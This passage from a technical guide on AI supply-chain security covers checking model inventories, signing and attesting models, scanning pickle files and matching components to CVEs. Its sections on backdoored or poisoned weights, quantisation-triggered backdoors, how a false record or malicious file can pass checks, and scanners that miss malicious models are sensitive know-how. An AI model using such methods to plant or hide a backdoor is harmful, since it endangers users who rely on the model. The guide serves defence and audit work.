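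Next, the buyer should read the text fields. A search for "unknown", "N/A", "TODO" and "More Information Needed" finds the obvious placeholders. A description is also effectively empty if it would fit another model just as well, as "a powerful language model for many tasks" would.

The supplier should explain any blank fields. If it has marked one "withheld" rather than "unknown", the buyer can negotiate or ask for a private inspection. SPDX's `NoAssertion` value, which AIGen uses when a licence is unclear, doesn't distinguish between the two, so the buyer should ask which one applies. If the supplier marks the whole inventory `complete` but lists no training data for several models, it should explain that too.

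Finally, the buyer should compare the inventory with the product, starting from the files on disk. If the model files are in a folder called `models`, this script lists every file whose hash does not appear in the inventory:

```
find models -type f | while read -r f; do
  h=$(sha256sum "$f" | cut -d' ' -f1)
  grep -qi "$h" bom.json || echo "not listed: $f"
done
```

For the incomplete CycloneDX fragment in the previous section, the script would report the base model's second and third weight files, along with its configuration and tokenizer. The script doesn't cover outside services, so the buyer should also watch which web addresses the assistant contacts during a test and look for each one in the `services` list. For ordinary libraries, comparing a few installed versions with the inventory is a reasonable start. The command `pip show torch` prints the installed version of PyTorch.

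The buyer should send the inventory back if a weight file, adapter or outside service is missing, because the supplier has those facts and can correct the record quickly. But the buyer can accept "unknown" for the base model's training data, because the supplier may have no way to find out, and rejecting the inventory would only encourage it to write something vague next time. The buyer can keep a list of these gaps so that when someone withdraws a dataset, it knows which models might have been trained on it.

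## Checking that the inventory is true

A producer that supplies an AIBOM claims that the listed files are the ones it released, that it trained the model with the listed data and code, and that it left nothing out. The buyer's checks on arrival can find missing files and placeholder text, but they would miss a careful lie. A digital signature is good evidence for the claim about the files. The claim about training needs a record made by people or hardware that the producer doesn't control. The claim that nothing was left out is the hardest to support, and for most models the buyer has to trust the producer on it.

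### How a producer signs a model

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. OMS, the signing format that Maruseac and colleagues describe, works with ordinary keys and company certificates. It also works with Sigstore, a free service that lets people sign with a login instead of a key they have to guard for years. Suppose Example Lab signs the clinic's base model with Sigstore:

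1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. An employee logs in through the service that handles Example Lab's staff accounts. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this login to a new key pair and expires within minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest with the private key and then discards the key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to Rekor, a public log whose old entries nobody can change unnoticed.
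5. The program saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a small separate file, which Example Lab publishes with the model.

The clinic then verifies its download:

```
pip install model-signing
model_signing verify ./base-7b --signature base-7b.sig \
  --identity "$SIGNER" --identity_provider "$LOGIN_SERVICE"
```

The program checks the signature and certificate and hashes the files again. Verification fails if anyone has changed, removed or added a file. `$SIGNER` stands for the account that should have signed the model. The clinic has to know this account in advance, because anyone can sign a sabotaged model with their own account. It should get the name from Example Lab's website or a contract rather than the model's download page, because an attacker who took over the model's repository could edit that page to show a different signer.

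The signature should cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that producers often leave out when they sign only the weights. The clinic's developers could also put the AIBOM in the folder before signing, so that nobody can swap the AIBOM without invalidating the signature.

Even a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the account signed the files. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that when an attacker publishes a package with a stolen access token, the registry's signature is the same as on a genuine release. Sigstore's short-lived certificates are meant to limit the damage from such a theft, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

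### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls model signing experimental. That document tells users to verify version 4.2 and earlier through Sigstore, and version 5.0 onwards through a conventional certificate. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model site Kaggle has also integrated OMS.

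A buyer should check who signed a model, because the signer may not be its developer. NVIDIA's catalogue, for example, includes a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but the buyer has to trust NVIDIA that they match Meta's.

Signatures also help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking a model's signature when a server downloads the model is still a manual job. An add-on for Kubernetes, which is software for running containers, can verify a model before the program that uses it starts, but it acts only on programs that an administrator has labelled. If the administrator forgets the label, the add-on doesn't check the model.

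### Quantised copies

Suppose the clinic downloads a volunteer's four-bit copy of its base model. Example Lab's signature covers the 16-bit original, so the clinic can't use it to check the copy. The volunteer could sign the copy, but could do so even after inserting a backdoor. The clinic would have to repeat the quantisation from the signed original and see whether it gets the same file.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often quantisation can be repeated from what a repository records. The study covered the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. The missing information was usually the build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the quantising program), and GGUF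 has no field for it.

These details matter because of rounding. Some builds multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each step. The difference can change the scale that the program picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the files in four repositories and at first matched none of the files of the common four-bit type. After they supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the precision of each layer, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors.

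Liu and Tsai recommend that verifiers accept only exact matches. In their tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from harmless rounding differences. For the clinic's model, that would be 14 million weights. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tried, with almost no loss of quality.

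The clinic could more easily verify the 16-bit original and quantise it on its own computer. This removes the volunteer from the supply chain but leaves one known attack. Someone can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but become harmful when quantised, even if the clinic quantises them correctly. The clinic should therefore test the 4-bit version it will run.

### Recording a training run

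To check that the developers trained the adapter on the 40,000 letters, a buyer needs an attestation of the training run. A signature on the adapter is no evidence of what it was trained on. Several systems use in-toto, a framework for signed records of each step in making software. An in-toto record lists the hashes of a step's inputs and outputs. If the hash of the letters is among the inputs and the hash of the adapter is among the outputs, the record links the two.

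If developers write such a record themselves, they can name any dataset they like. TAIBOM, a scheme by Safronov and colleagues, has this weakness. They sign every dataset, program, settings file and set of weights, along with the links between them, so that any later change can be detected. They state that the scheme depends on trustworthy data providers and signers, so it gives little protection against a developer who lies from the start.

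One proposal for datasets too large to sign conveniently is to sign a sample of the blocks. That would be poor security, because if the signature covers 1% of the blocks, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99% chance of escaping notice. The training program has to read all the data anyway, so it can hash the data as it reads and then sign only one root hash.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, have an independent platform do the training and write the record. A developer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings. The platform then does the following:

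1. It runs a fixed training program in an isolated container.
2. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs an in-toto record of them.
3. It writes a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to the record, and signs that too.

Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because it could falsify the record. This restriction makes the record believable but limits what developers can train. The prototype accepts only approved TensorFlow jobs on tables and images, so the clinic's developers could not have trained their adapter there. A buyer also has to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

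Another approach is to trust the processor. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, which shields a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, using a key that the manufacturer certifies.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs a known training program in the shielded area that Intel's SGX provides. The program hashes the data as it reads it, trains the model and hashes the result. The processor signs these hashes together with a hash of the program. A buyer checks the signature against Intel's certificate and confirms that a trusted party has approved the program. If the producer had altered the program to misreport the data, its hash would differ from that of the approved program.

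*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses a newer Intel technology, TDX, which shields a whole virtual machine. Atlas makes a signed record at each stage from data preparation to deployment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a buyer can trace the chain back from the finished model. Atlas keeps the records in a public log based on Rekor.

| System | Whom the buyer has to trust | Measured cost | Largest test |
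|---|---|---|---|
| TAIBOM | Data providers and everyone who signs | None reported | None reported |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator and its software | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per run | A training run of about four minutes |
| Atlas | Intel, the log's operator and whoever verifies the records | Under 8% more training time | Fine-tuning models of roughly 2 billion weights |
| Laminator | Intel and whoever approves the training program | At most 0.32% more training time | A model with 14.7 million weights |

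These figures measure different things. AIBoMGen's figure is the time it takes to write the record, which stayed about the same whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. Laminator's 0.32% is the time added to training that already runs inside the shielded area, so it leaves out any slowdown from the shielding. Spoczynski and colleagues cite another study that put that slowdown below 10% for fine-tuning models such as Llama 2. They describe their own 8% as preliminary.

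None of the four papers reports a trial in which someone tampered with data, code or weights and counted how many changes the system caught. The summary of the AIBoMGen paper states that the system reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts, but the paper supports this only by describing possible attacks and the defences against them. A changed file is easy to detect, but an attacker might be able to escape from AIBoMGen's container, steal its signing key or break the processor's protection. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked processor key would undermine Laminator's records, and cite a 2018 attack that extracted such keys from SGX.

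Another obstacle is that attestation must work on graphics processors, where developers train nearly all large models. Duddu and colleagues ran their tests on an ordinary processor, where a text classifier with 2 million weights took 59 hours to train. They planned to extend Laminator to NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor with its own trusted execution environment. Spoczynski and colleagues also list attestation for graphics processors as a gap.

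### Why a model cannot prove what it never learned from

Suppose Example Lab lists five datasets for the base model and the clinic wants to know whether there was a sixth. The clinic can't tell from the weights, because they don't record which document caused which change. Training a second model on the five datasets and comparing the weights wouldn't help either, since a different random start gives unrelated weights.

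Researchers have instead tried to identify a model's training text from its behaviour. A model tends to predict text it was trained on more confidently than similar text it wasn't, so a membership test compares the model's confidence in a document with its confidence in documents known to be new to it. Testing a single document gives weak results, because a model can confidently predict a standard closing line in a clinic letter without having been trained on that letter.

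Testing many documents together works better than testing one. Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of documents that a model wasn't trained on. If a tester runs it on 1,000 documents from the suspected sixth dataset and the model was trained on none of them, it should flag about 50, give or take 15. Ninety flags would be strong evidence that the model was trained on at least some of them. But the comparison documents have to be similar to the suspected ones. If they are all newer, the test may be detecting the difference in age rather than whether the model was trained on the documents. A positive result also doesn't identify the dataset, since the same web page can appear in several.

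By planning ahead, a publisher can get firmer evidence that a model was trained on its dataset. It generates 1,000 random sentences, hides one in the dataset and keeps the other 999 private. A model that wasn't trained on the dataset has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the hidden sentence a higher probability than all the others.

None of these tests can show that a text was absent. A tester would expect 50 flags out of 1,000 if Example Lab never used the dataset, but also if the model saw each document once and retained too little for the test to detect. Duddu and colleagues call membership tests unreliable and ineffective for auditing. That judgement is fair for a buyer who wants confirmation that a dataset wasn't used, but the tests are more useful to a data owner looking for evidence of use.

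### Proving which data went in

A proof of training data can rule out undeclared datasets. If a producer can prove that a model came from random starting weights and exactly the five datasets listed in its inventory, then the producer did not train it on a sixth.

In a 2021 proposal, the producer saves the weights at intervals during training, together with the examples used in each interval. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. The verifier has to allow for small differences, because the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware. Later work showed that a dishonest producer can evade the check, and Duddu and colleagues consider the method unreliable.

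A zero-knowledge proof leaves no such slack, because it proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly. The producer can give it without revealing the data, but generating it takes a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment with logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model than a neural network, in which training and proving took 72 seconds for a single pass through 262,144 records. They wrote in 2024 that extending such proofs to neural networks was still an open problem because of the overhead. With another cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, the producer would have to train the model again for every buyer who wanted to check it.

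Hardware-backed records are the most practical way for now to check what a model was trained on. If an approved program in a shielded area starts from random weights and can read only the files it hashes, its record rules out any other data in that run. A run that starts from an existing model needs an equally good record for that model. The clinic's developers could in principle prove that they trained the adapter on only the 40,000 letters, but this would not show what Example Lab's base model was trained on.

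The buyer also needs a way to check whether the listed data contains a particular document. The buyer can search a public dataset directly. For private data, the producer can sort the documents' hashes before building the hash tree, then show that a document is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that its hash would fall between. This method can rule out only exact copies of the document.

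### How a false record can still pass

| Check | A careless producer may | A dishonest producer may |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the files | Sign a folder that contains last month's adapter | Sign a model with a backdoor |
| Record of the training run | Train on letters with wrong doses, all correctly hashed | Train on text written by another model that learned from a banned dataset |
| Membership test | Test ten documents and report that the dataset is absent | Reword the documents before training |
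| "Complete" marking in the AIBOM | Forget the moderation service | Leave out a dataset and mark the list complete anyway |

The most worrying entry is probably the text from another model. It could introduce a harmful influence through a dataset with an innocent name, even if every hash in the record were correct and the hardware worked as intended. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that AIBoMGen similarly accepts poisoned data as long as its format is valid.

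The usual reply is that a signature at least shows who is responsible for a false record. Radanliev and colleagues point to signatures and append-only logs as a way to stop signers from later denying their records. Suppose the adapter starts writing wrong doses, and the developers insist that they never trained it on the faulty letters. If they signed an AIBOM containing the root hash of those letters, and a public log shows that they did so before the sale, they can't replace it with a cleaner version or blame the buyer for editing the file. This is useful because it gives producers a reason to check their records before signing them.

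Holding a producer to its signed statements works less well if the producer has gone out of business or can plausibly say that someone stole its login. A producer that fears being held to its statements may also mark more fields "unknown", since a signature on an empty field commits it to nothing. The buyer's contract should therefore name the fields that the producer has to fill in and stand behind.

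Responsibility for a claim also becomes unclear when one company repeats another's statement. If the clinic's developers copy Example Lab's list of datasets into their AIBOM and sign it, they can fairly say they copied it in good faith. They should include Example Lab's signed statement, if there is one, so that a buyer can see who first made the claim.

A signature also stays valid after new problems are found in what it covers. If researchers discover next year that one of the five datasets was poisoned, the signatures on the base model and its training record will still verify. Safronov and colleagues leave the withdrawal of such attestations to future work. Until a working method exists, a buyer who has verified every signature still needs to check the listed components for newly reported problems.

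## Matching the inventory against known vulnerabilities

A clinic may discover four kinds of problem after installing an AI system. The code around the model can have a flaw. A model file can run an attacker's code when the system loads it. Someone may have tampered with the weights, for instance by training in a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Finally, weights that nobody has tampered with can still produce unwanted output, such as an adult dose in a letter about a child.

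A scanner that compares an inventory with a vulnerability database works well only for flaws in code.

| What is wrong | Identifier | Where to look | What the inventory has to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the code around the model | CVE, often with several aliases | Public vulnerability databases | Purl and version |
| Model file that runs code when loaded | Usually none for the file, but a CVE for the program that loads it if that program is at fault | A file scanner, or the hosting site's scan results | File hash and file format |
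| Tampered weights | Rarely a CVE | Notices from the developer or hosting site | File hashes and parent model |
| Unwanted behaviour of sound weights | An entry in a database of AI flaws or incidents, if someone has reported it | Those databases and the developer's own channels | Model name, version and parent model |

CVEs cover only a small part of the security issues people report in AI projects. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% of them had a CVE. Many of the discussions were probably questions or duplicates, so the share of actual flaws without a CVE is probably lower than this figure suggests, but a clinic that searches only for CVEs will still miss many flaws.

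### Looking up PyTorch 2.5.1

A scanner should immediately find one flaw in the clinic's assistant, CVE-2025-32434, which affects PyTorch's `torch.load` function. This function opens saved models, which are normally pickle files. Its `weights_only=True` option restricts what code such a file can call, but in 2025 Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run code even with this option on.

GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates the flaw critical and gives the affected package as `pkg:pypi/torch`, in every version before 2.6.0. A scanner finds the match like this:

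1. It reads `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1` in the inventory.
2. It removes the version and looks up all advisories for `pkg:pypi/torch`.
3. It checks whether 2.5.1 is lower than 2.6.0, the first fixed version.
4. It reports CVE-2025-32434.

The CycloneDX fragment shown earlier leaves out PyTorch, so a scanner would report nothing for it. Small errors in a complete inventory can have the same effect. On PyPI, the main site for Python packages, PyTorch is called `torch`. GitLab's database has separate entries for the flaw under `torch` and `pytorch`, but GitHub's advisory has only `torch`. If someone typed `pkg:pypi/pytorch@2.5.1` into the inventory, a scanner using GitLab's data could find the flaw, but one using GitHub's would not.

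Version numbers can also cause scanners to miss vulnerabilities. Copies of PyTorch built for NVIDIA's graphics processors often have a version like `2.5.1+cu124`. A scanner that follows Python's version rules treats this as 2.5.1, but one that looks for the exact text in a list of affected versions finds no match.

Scanners can make the opposite error with Linux distributions, reporting a repaired package as vulnerable. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a security update from Debian, which usually adds a fix to the older version it already ships instead of moving to a new one. A scanner that compares only upstream version numbers will not detect such a fix. The inventory should therefore give the Debian copy a Debian purl, beginning `pkg:deb/debian`, and the scanner should use Debian's advisories.

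The flaw also has several names. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists three aliases, from GitHub, the Python community and the software packager Bitnami. The EU's database lists it as EUVD-2025-11856. A clinic that runs two scanners should merge their results by alias, or it may investigate the same flaw twice.

OpenCVE lists the flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 but an estimated chance of only 1.2% that attackers will exploit it in the near future. The flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Those figures describe PyTorch users in general, but the clinic's risk depends on which files its assistant loads and how it loads them.

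### From a match to a VEX statement

The base model is not exposed. It consists of safetensors files, which the inference server opens with a separate library that never calls `torch.load`. The adapter is a pickle file, so it may be exposed. The developers can look for calls to the function in the installed assistant:

```
grep -rn "torch.load" ./letter-assistant --include="*.py"
```

This also finds calls in library code that the assistant never uses, so a developer has to work out which call opens the adapter and with what setting.

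| PyTorch version | `weights_only` | Does CVE-2025-32434 apply? | Could a malicious adapter run code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 | On | Yes | Yes, through the flaw |
| 2.5.1 | Off | No | Yes, because nothing restricts it |
| 2.6.0 | On | No | Not through this flaw |
| 2.6.0 | Off | No | Yes, because nothing restricts it |

If the option were off, the developers could truthfully state that CVE-2025-32434 doesn't affect the assistant, even though the assistant would run any code in a pickle file it loaded. The option is quite likely to be off in older software, because PyTorch turned it on by default only in version 2.6.0. A buyer should therefore ask both whether the CVE applies and how the assistant loads pickle files.

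An attacker would still have to get a malicious adapter onto the clinic's machine. If the server checks the adapter's signature before loading it, replacing the file is much harder.

A VEX statement covers a product, and the assistant contains both kinds of file. To show both outcomes, suppose the developers also sell a basic edition without the adapter, and that the full edition loads the adapter with `weights_only` on. In CycloneDX the two statements would look like this:

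```json
"vulnerabilities": [
  {
    "id": "CVE-2025-32434",
    "analysis": {
      "state": "not_affected",
      "justification": "code_not_reachable",
      "detail": "Loads only safetensors files; never calls torch.load"
    },
    "affects": [{ "ref": "assistant-basic" }]
  },
  {
    "id": "CVE-2025-32434",
    "analysis": {
      "state": "exploitable",
      "response": ["update"],
      "detail": "Loads a pickle adapter with weights_only=True"
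    },
    "affects": [{ "ref": "assistant" }]
  }
]
```

Until the developers know how the server loads the adapter, the state for the full edition should be `in_triage`, which means they are still investigating. They also have to review the basic edition's `not_affected` statement whenever the product changes, because it may no longer be true if a later release loads even one pickle file.

All of this depends on the file format, which the G7 minimum elements do not require. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives size, architecture and training settings as examples of model properties, but not the format of the weight file, though it does mention format for datasets. A producer could therefore fill in all 50 elements and leave the clinic unable to tell whether a pickle flaw matters. The element for known vulnerabilities doesn't solve this, because a fixed link to the producer's security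 page satisfies it, and a scanner may find no VEX statement there.

The developers can add the format as a CycloneDX property, such as `example:weight-format` with the value `pickle`. They should determine the format from the file's contents rather than its name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test in which the scanner PickleScan recognised a malicious pickle file under some file extensions but reported "not a pickle" when the same file was uploaded under others.

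### Vulnerability records with no product identifier

The PyTorch lookup works because GitHub's advisory contains a purl. Many scanners rely instead on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is run by NIST, the US standards agency. NVD analysts add details to CVE records, a process NIST calls enrichment. These details include the affected products, identified using a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that automated tools use these names to find vulnerable products in an organisation's systems.

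In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. They now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", which includes programs that run with elevated privileges or have direct access to computing resources.

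Other records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them lowest priority and doesn't schedule them for enrichment. It also moved its whole backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will do it as resources allow.

A scanner that matches only by CPE name misses any vulnerability whose record lacks one, and its report looks the same as if the software had no known vulnerabilities. Organisations that assign CVEs can add the name, but they don't always do so. For example, two records from November 2026 are listed under Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Amazon's record for its coding service Kiro Web includes a CPE name, so such a scanner could match it on the day of publication. The record for REMS, a program with a chat assistant, gives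 the vendor, product and version only as text, so the scanner could not match it until someone added a CPE name.

NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the assigning organisation has provided one. It re-analyses a changed record only if it knows the change materially affects its earlier work, so a correction to the list of affected versions could take longer to reach scanners.

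The clinic should use at least one scanner that searches by purl. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended putting purls in SBOMs and querying them directly, because inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers lead to false matches. The clinic can also ask the supplier how the scanner handles records without CPE names. A good scanner would flag a possible match on the software's plain name for a person to check.

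The number of records will probably keep growing, since AI models now find many software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVEs in 2026 by August. The CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVEs to flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires both companies to identify each product by its repository or download and to give the most usable version information they can. Those records should be easier for scanners to match than a record like the one for REMS. The pilot does not cover flaws in the models themselves.

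### Scanning model files

The clinic won't find a malicious pickle file in any database if nobody has reported it, so someone has to examine the file itself. Pickle files are still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

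Most instructions in a pickle file do routine work, such as creating a list. The risky ones import a Python function, call it, or change an existing object. A scanner reads the instructions without running them and notes which functions the file would import. It then compares these functions with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of harmless ones, or both.

A denylist misses any dangerous function that its authors didn't think of, while an allowlist raises an alarm for any unusual but harmless one. Qin and colleagues measured the effect on pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result:

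| Scanner | Type of list | Share of files it could scan | False alarms among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Both | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Files that Hugging Face had not scanned may be unusual, so these rates might not hold elsewhere. But Hugging Face's own results also leave many files to check. It had labelled 5,840 of the pickle files in the popular repositories "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". All three scanners had flagged the 21 "unsafe" files, but Qin and colleagues counted every one as benign.

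Scanners also miss malicious files. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that ModelScan classified nine malicious models as harmless. Most of them used functions missing from its denylist, and others loaded harmful content from a location it didn't scan. Another scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40 of 84 malicious models. A scanner can also miss harmful content because it unpacks a file differently from the program that will load it.

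Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe label any of them gives. This catches files one scanner misses, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading process without running anything dangerous. It then assesses how the file uses each imported function, because a function that is harmless when it rebuilds a layer of a model may be suspicious elsewhere. On 959 benign and 92 malicious models, DITTO missed none of the malicious ones and raised false alarms for 0.7% of the benign ones. However, the team also built the test set, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to DITTO. Even without these limitations, zero misses in 92 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

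False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. Suppose a hospital group checks 1,000 pickle files, one of which is malicious. A scanner with a 25% false-alarm rate, roughly PickleScan's overall rate in the study, would flag about 250 harmless files. A scanner with DITTO's rate would flag about seven. Staff can investigate seven files properly, but after the first hundred false alarms they will probably start approving files without checking them.

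A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's `weights_only` option, blocks forbidden functions instead of reporting them. Qin and colleagues note that PickleBall, another restricted loader, refused to load 51 of 252 benign models in its own evaluation. Restricted loaders can also be vulnerable, as CVE-2025-32434 shows. The clinic has only one pickle file, so it would do better to ask the developers for the adapter in safetensors format than to rely on a scanner or loader.

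None of these tools checks whether the weights themselves are sound. Every pickle scanner will pass a safetensors file, even if its weights contain a backdoor.

### Should a model have its own CVEs?

If someone found a backdoor in the clinic's base model, a CVE record listing the affected commits would let every scanner that reads CVE records warn its users. People disagree about whether the CVE system should cover models.

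NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models generally shouldn't be assigned CVEs. It compares an attack on a model to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the commands. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is likewise working as trained, and the application should have controlled what reached it. If a pickle file runs code, the fault is in the file format or the loading program.

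NVIDIA proposes two conditions for assigning a CVE to a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users find and fix it. Almost nothing meets both conditions, since any model open to unrestricted queries may leak training data or respond to adversarial prompts. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because a particular set of files then has a reproducible fault.

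The second test is a good one. If a copy of the clinic's model were backdoored, its users could identify exactly which files to remove from a CVE for that copy. A CVE stating that the model sometimes writes the wrong dose would help nobody, because most language models sometimes make this mistake.

But some flaws fall between these two cases. Amazon's record for Kiro Web describes a flaw that could let an attacker run commands when the service was used with certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon assigned the CVE to Kiro Web and fixed the problem there, as NVIDIA would recommend. Another company whose product uses GLM-5 might have a similar problem, but a scanner comparing that company's inventory with Amazon's record would find no match, because the models appear only in the record's description.

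CVEs for AI applications are now fairly common. The weakness category for prompt injection, in which hostile text makes a model ignore its developer's instructions, had 32 CVE records by early December 2026. At least one looks mislabelled, since it describes an ordinary privilege flaw in the operating system IBM i. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one record in the NVD, as of September 2022, that concerned a machine-learning model. It described how an attacker could copy the model behind Proofpoint's spam filter and use the copy to get past the filter.

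OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its policy on assigning CVEs, which covers exploitable flaws in software that it distributes. The policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), false statements and other problems with a model's behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also generally assigns no CVE for flaws on its own servers. If the provider of the clinic's moderation service has a similar policy, the clinic may never hear of a flaw that the provider has quietly fixed. Amazon, by contrast, published a CVE for Kiro Web, a hosted service, even though customers didn't need to do anything.

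In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that the CVE Program's AI Working Group was drafting a document on when AI flaws should get a CVE. According to later board minutes, by October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how programs load models. The group had concluded that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Board members asked for clear criteria and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

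Some security companies want the CVE system to do more. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards inside established frameworks such as the CVE Program. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that without shared identifiers, researchers describe the same data-poisoning method in different ways, which makes it harder to detect and fix. Both companies sell security products and would benefit from more standard data. Still, Zafran's point is sound, because responders can't search for a problem that has a different name in every report.

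### The case for a register of model flaws

A separate register could give model flaws stable identifiers without broadening the definition of a CVE. The nearest thing so far is AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which volunteers can add to. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and noted that it doesn't currently cover problems in deployment or operation.

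One reason for the shortage may be that reporting a flaw is hard work. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's forms accept only reports about their own systems. The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53 across the 12 reporting systems. Only three allow anonymous reports, and four don't coordinate with other organisations. Most collect the model's name but have no standard fields for its version or how the reporter accessed it, though developers told the researchers they need both.

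Suppose the clinic's doctor notices the adult doses. The fault could be in the base model, the adapter or both, so the doctor would have to send one report to Example Lab and another to the assistant's developers. Other companies that use the same base model would not hear about the fault unless one of the recipients passed the report on.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI with advice from 49 experts. It lets someone fill in one form and send a machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases. It accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. This would save time for the person reporting the flaw, but someone still has to confirm it, merge duplicate reports, assign an identifier and keep the entry up to date.

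To support matching, a vulnerability entry would need the model's purl and commits, the hashes of its weight files, a test that reproduces the flaw, and, hardest to provide, a list of derived models that share the flaw. To match a quantised copy of the clinic's base model, a scanner would have to follow the lineage in the clinic's inventory and report the copy as possibly affected until someone had run the test.

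Identifiers would also let producers write VEX statements about weights, though the existing vocabulary fits poorly. CycloneDX's standard reasons for `not_affected` include missing code, unreachable code and various protections. None of them covers a test result, such as 500 runs on the quantised copy in which the fault never appeared. A producer can put that result in the `detail` field, but it is weak evidence if the fault occurs only occasionally, and `in_triage` may be the more accurate state.

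There are reasonable objections to such a register. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the developer has a fix, but a flaw in weights may have no complete fix, so a public entry could show attackers how to exploit it. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought that AI flaws attract unusual attention, which gives companies a strong incentive not to disclose them. The register could publicly name the affected models at once but restrict access to the test, and the clinic could still learn that its base model had a problem.

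## Patching the code around the model

The assistant's developers can fix CVE-2025-32434 by changing one version number, from PyTorch 2.5.1 to 2.6.0, but the new version may clash with other software, change the letters or fail on untested hardware. If a flaw has no fixed version, someone has to write new code, and developers increasingly give that job to an AI agent.

### From the alert to the merge

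A pipeline for the assistant could work like this:

1. The scanner raises an alert for PyTorch 2.5.1.
2. A program ranks the alert among the others that are waiting.
3. A dependency bot proposes version 2.6.0. If no fixed version exists, an AI agent writes a patch.
4. A build server installs the proposed versions and packages the assistant.
5. The server runs the project's tests.
6. It then checks the repair itself, starting with an attempt to repeat the attack. This step is patch validation.
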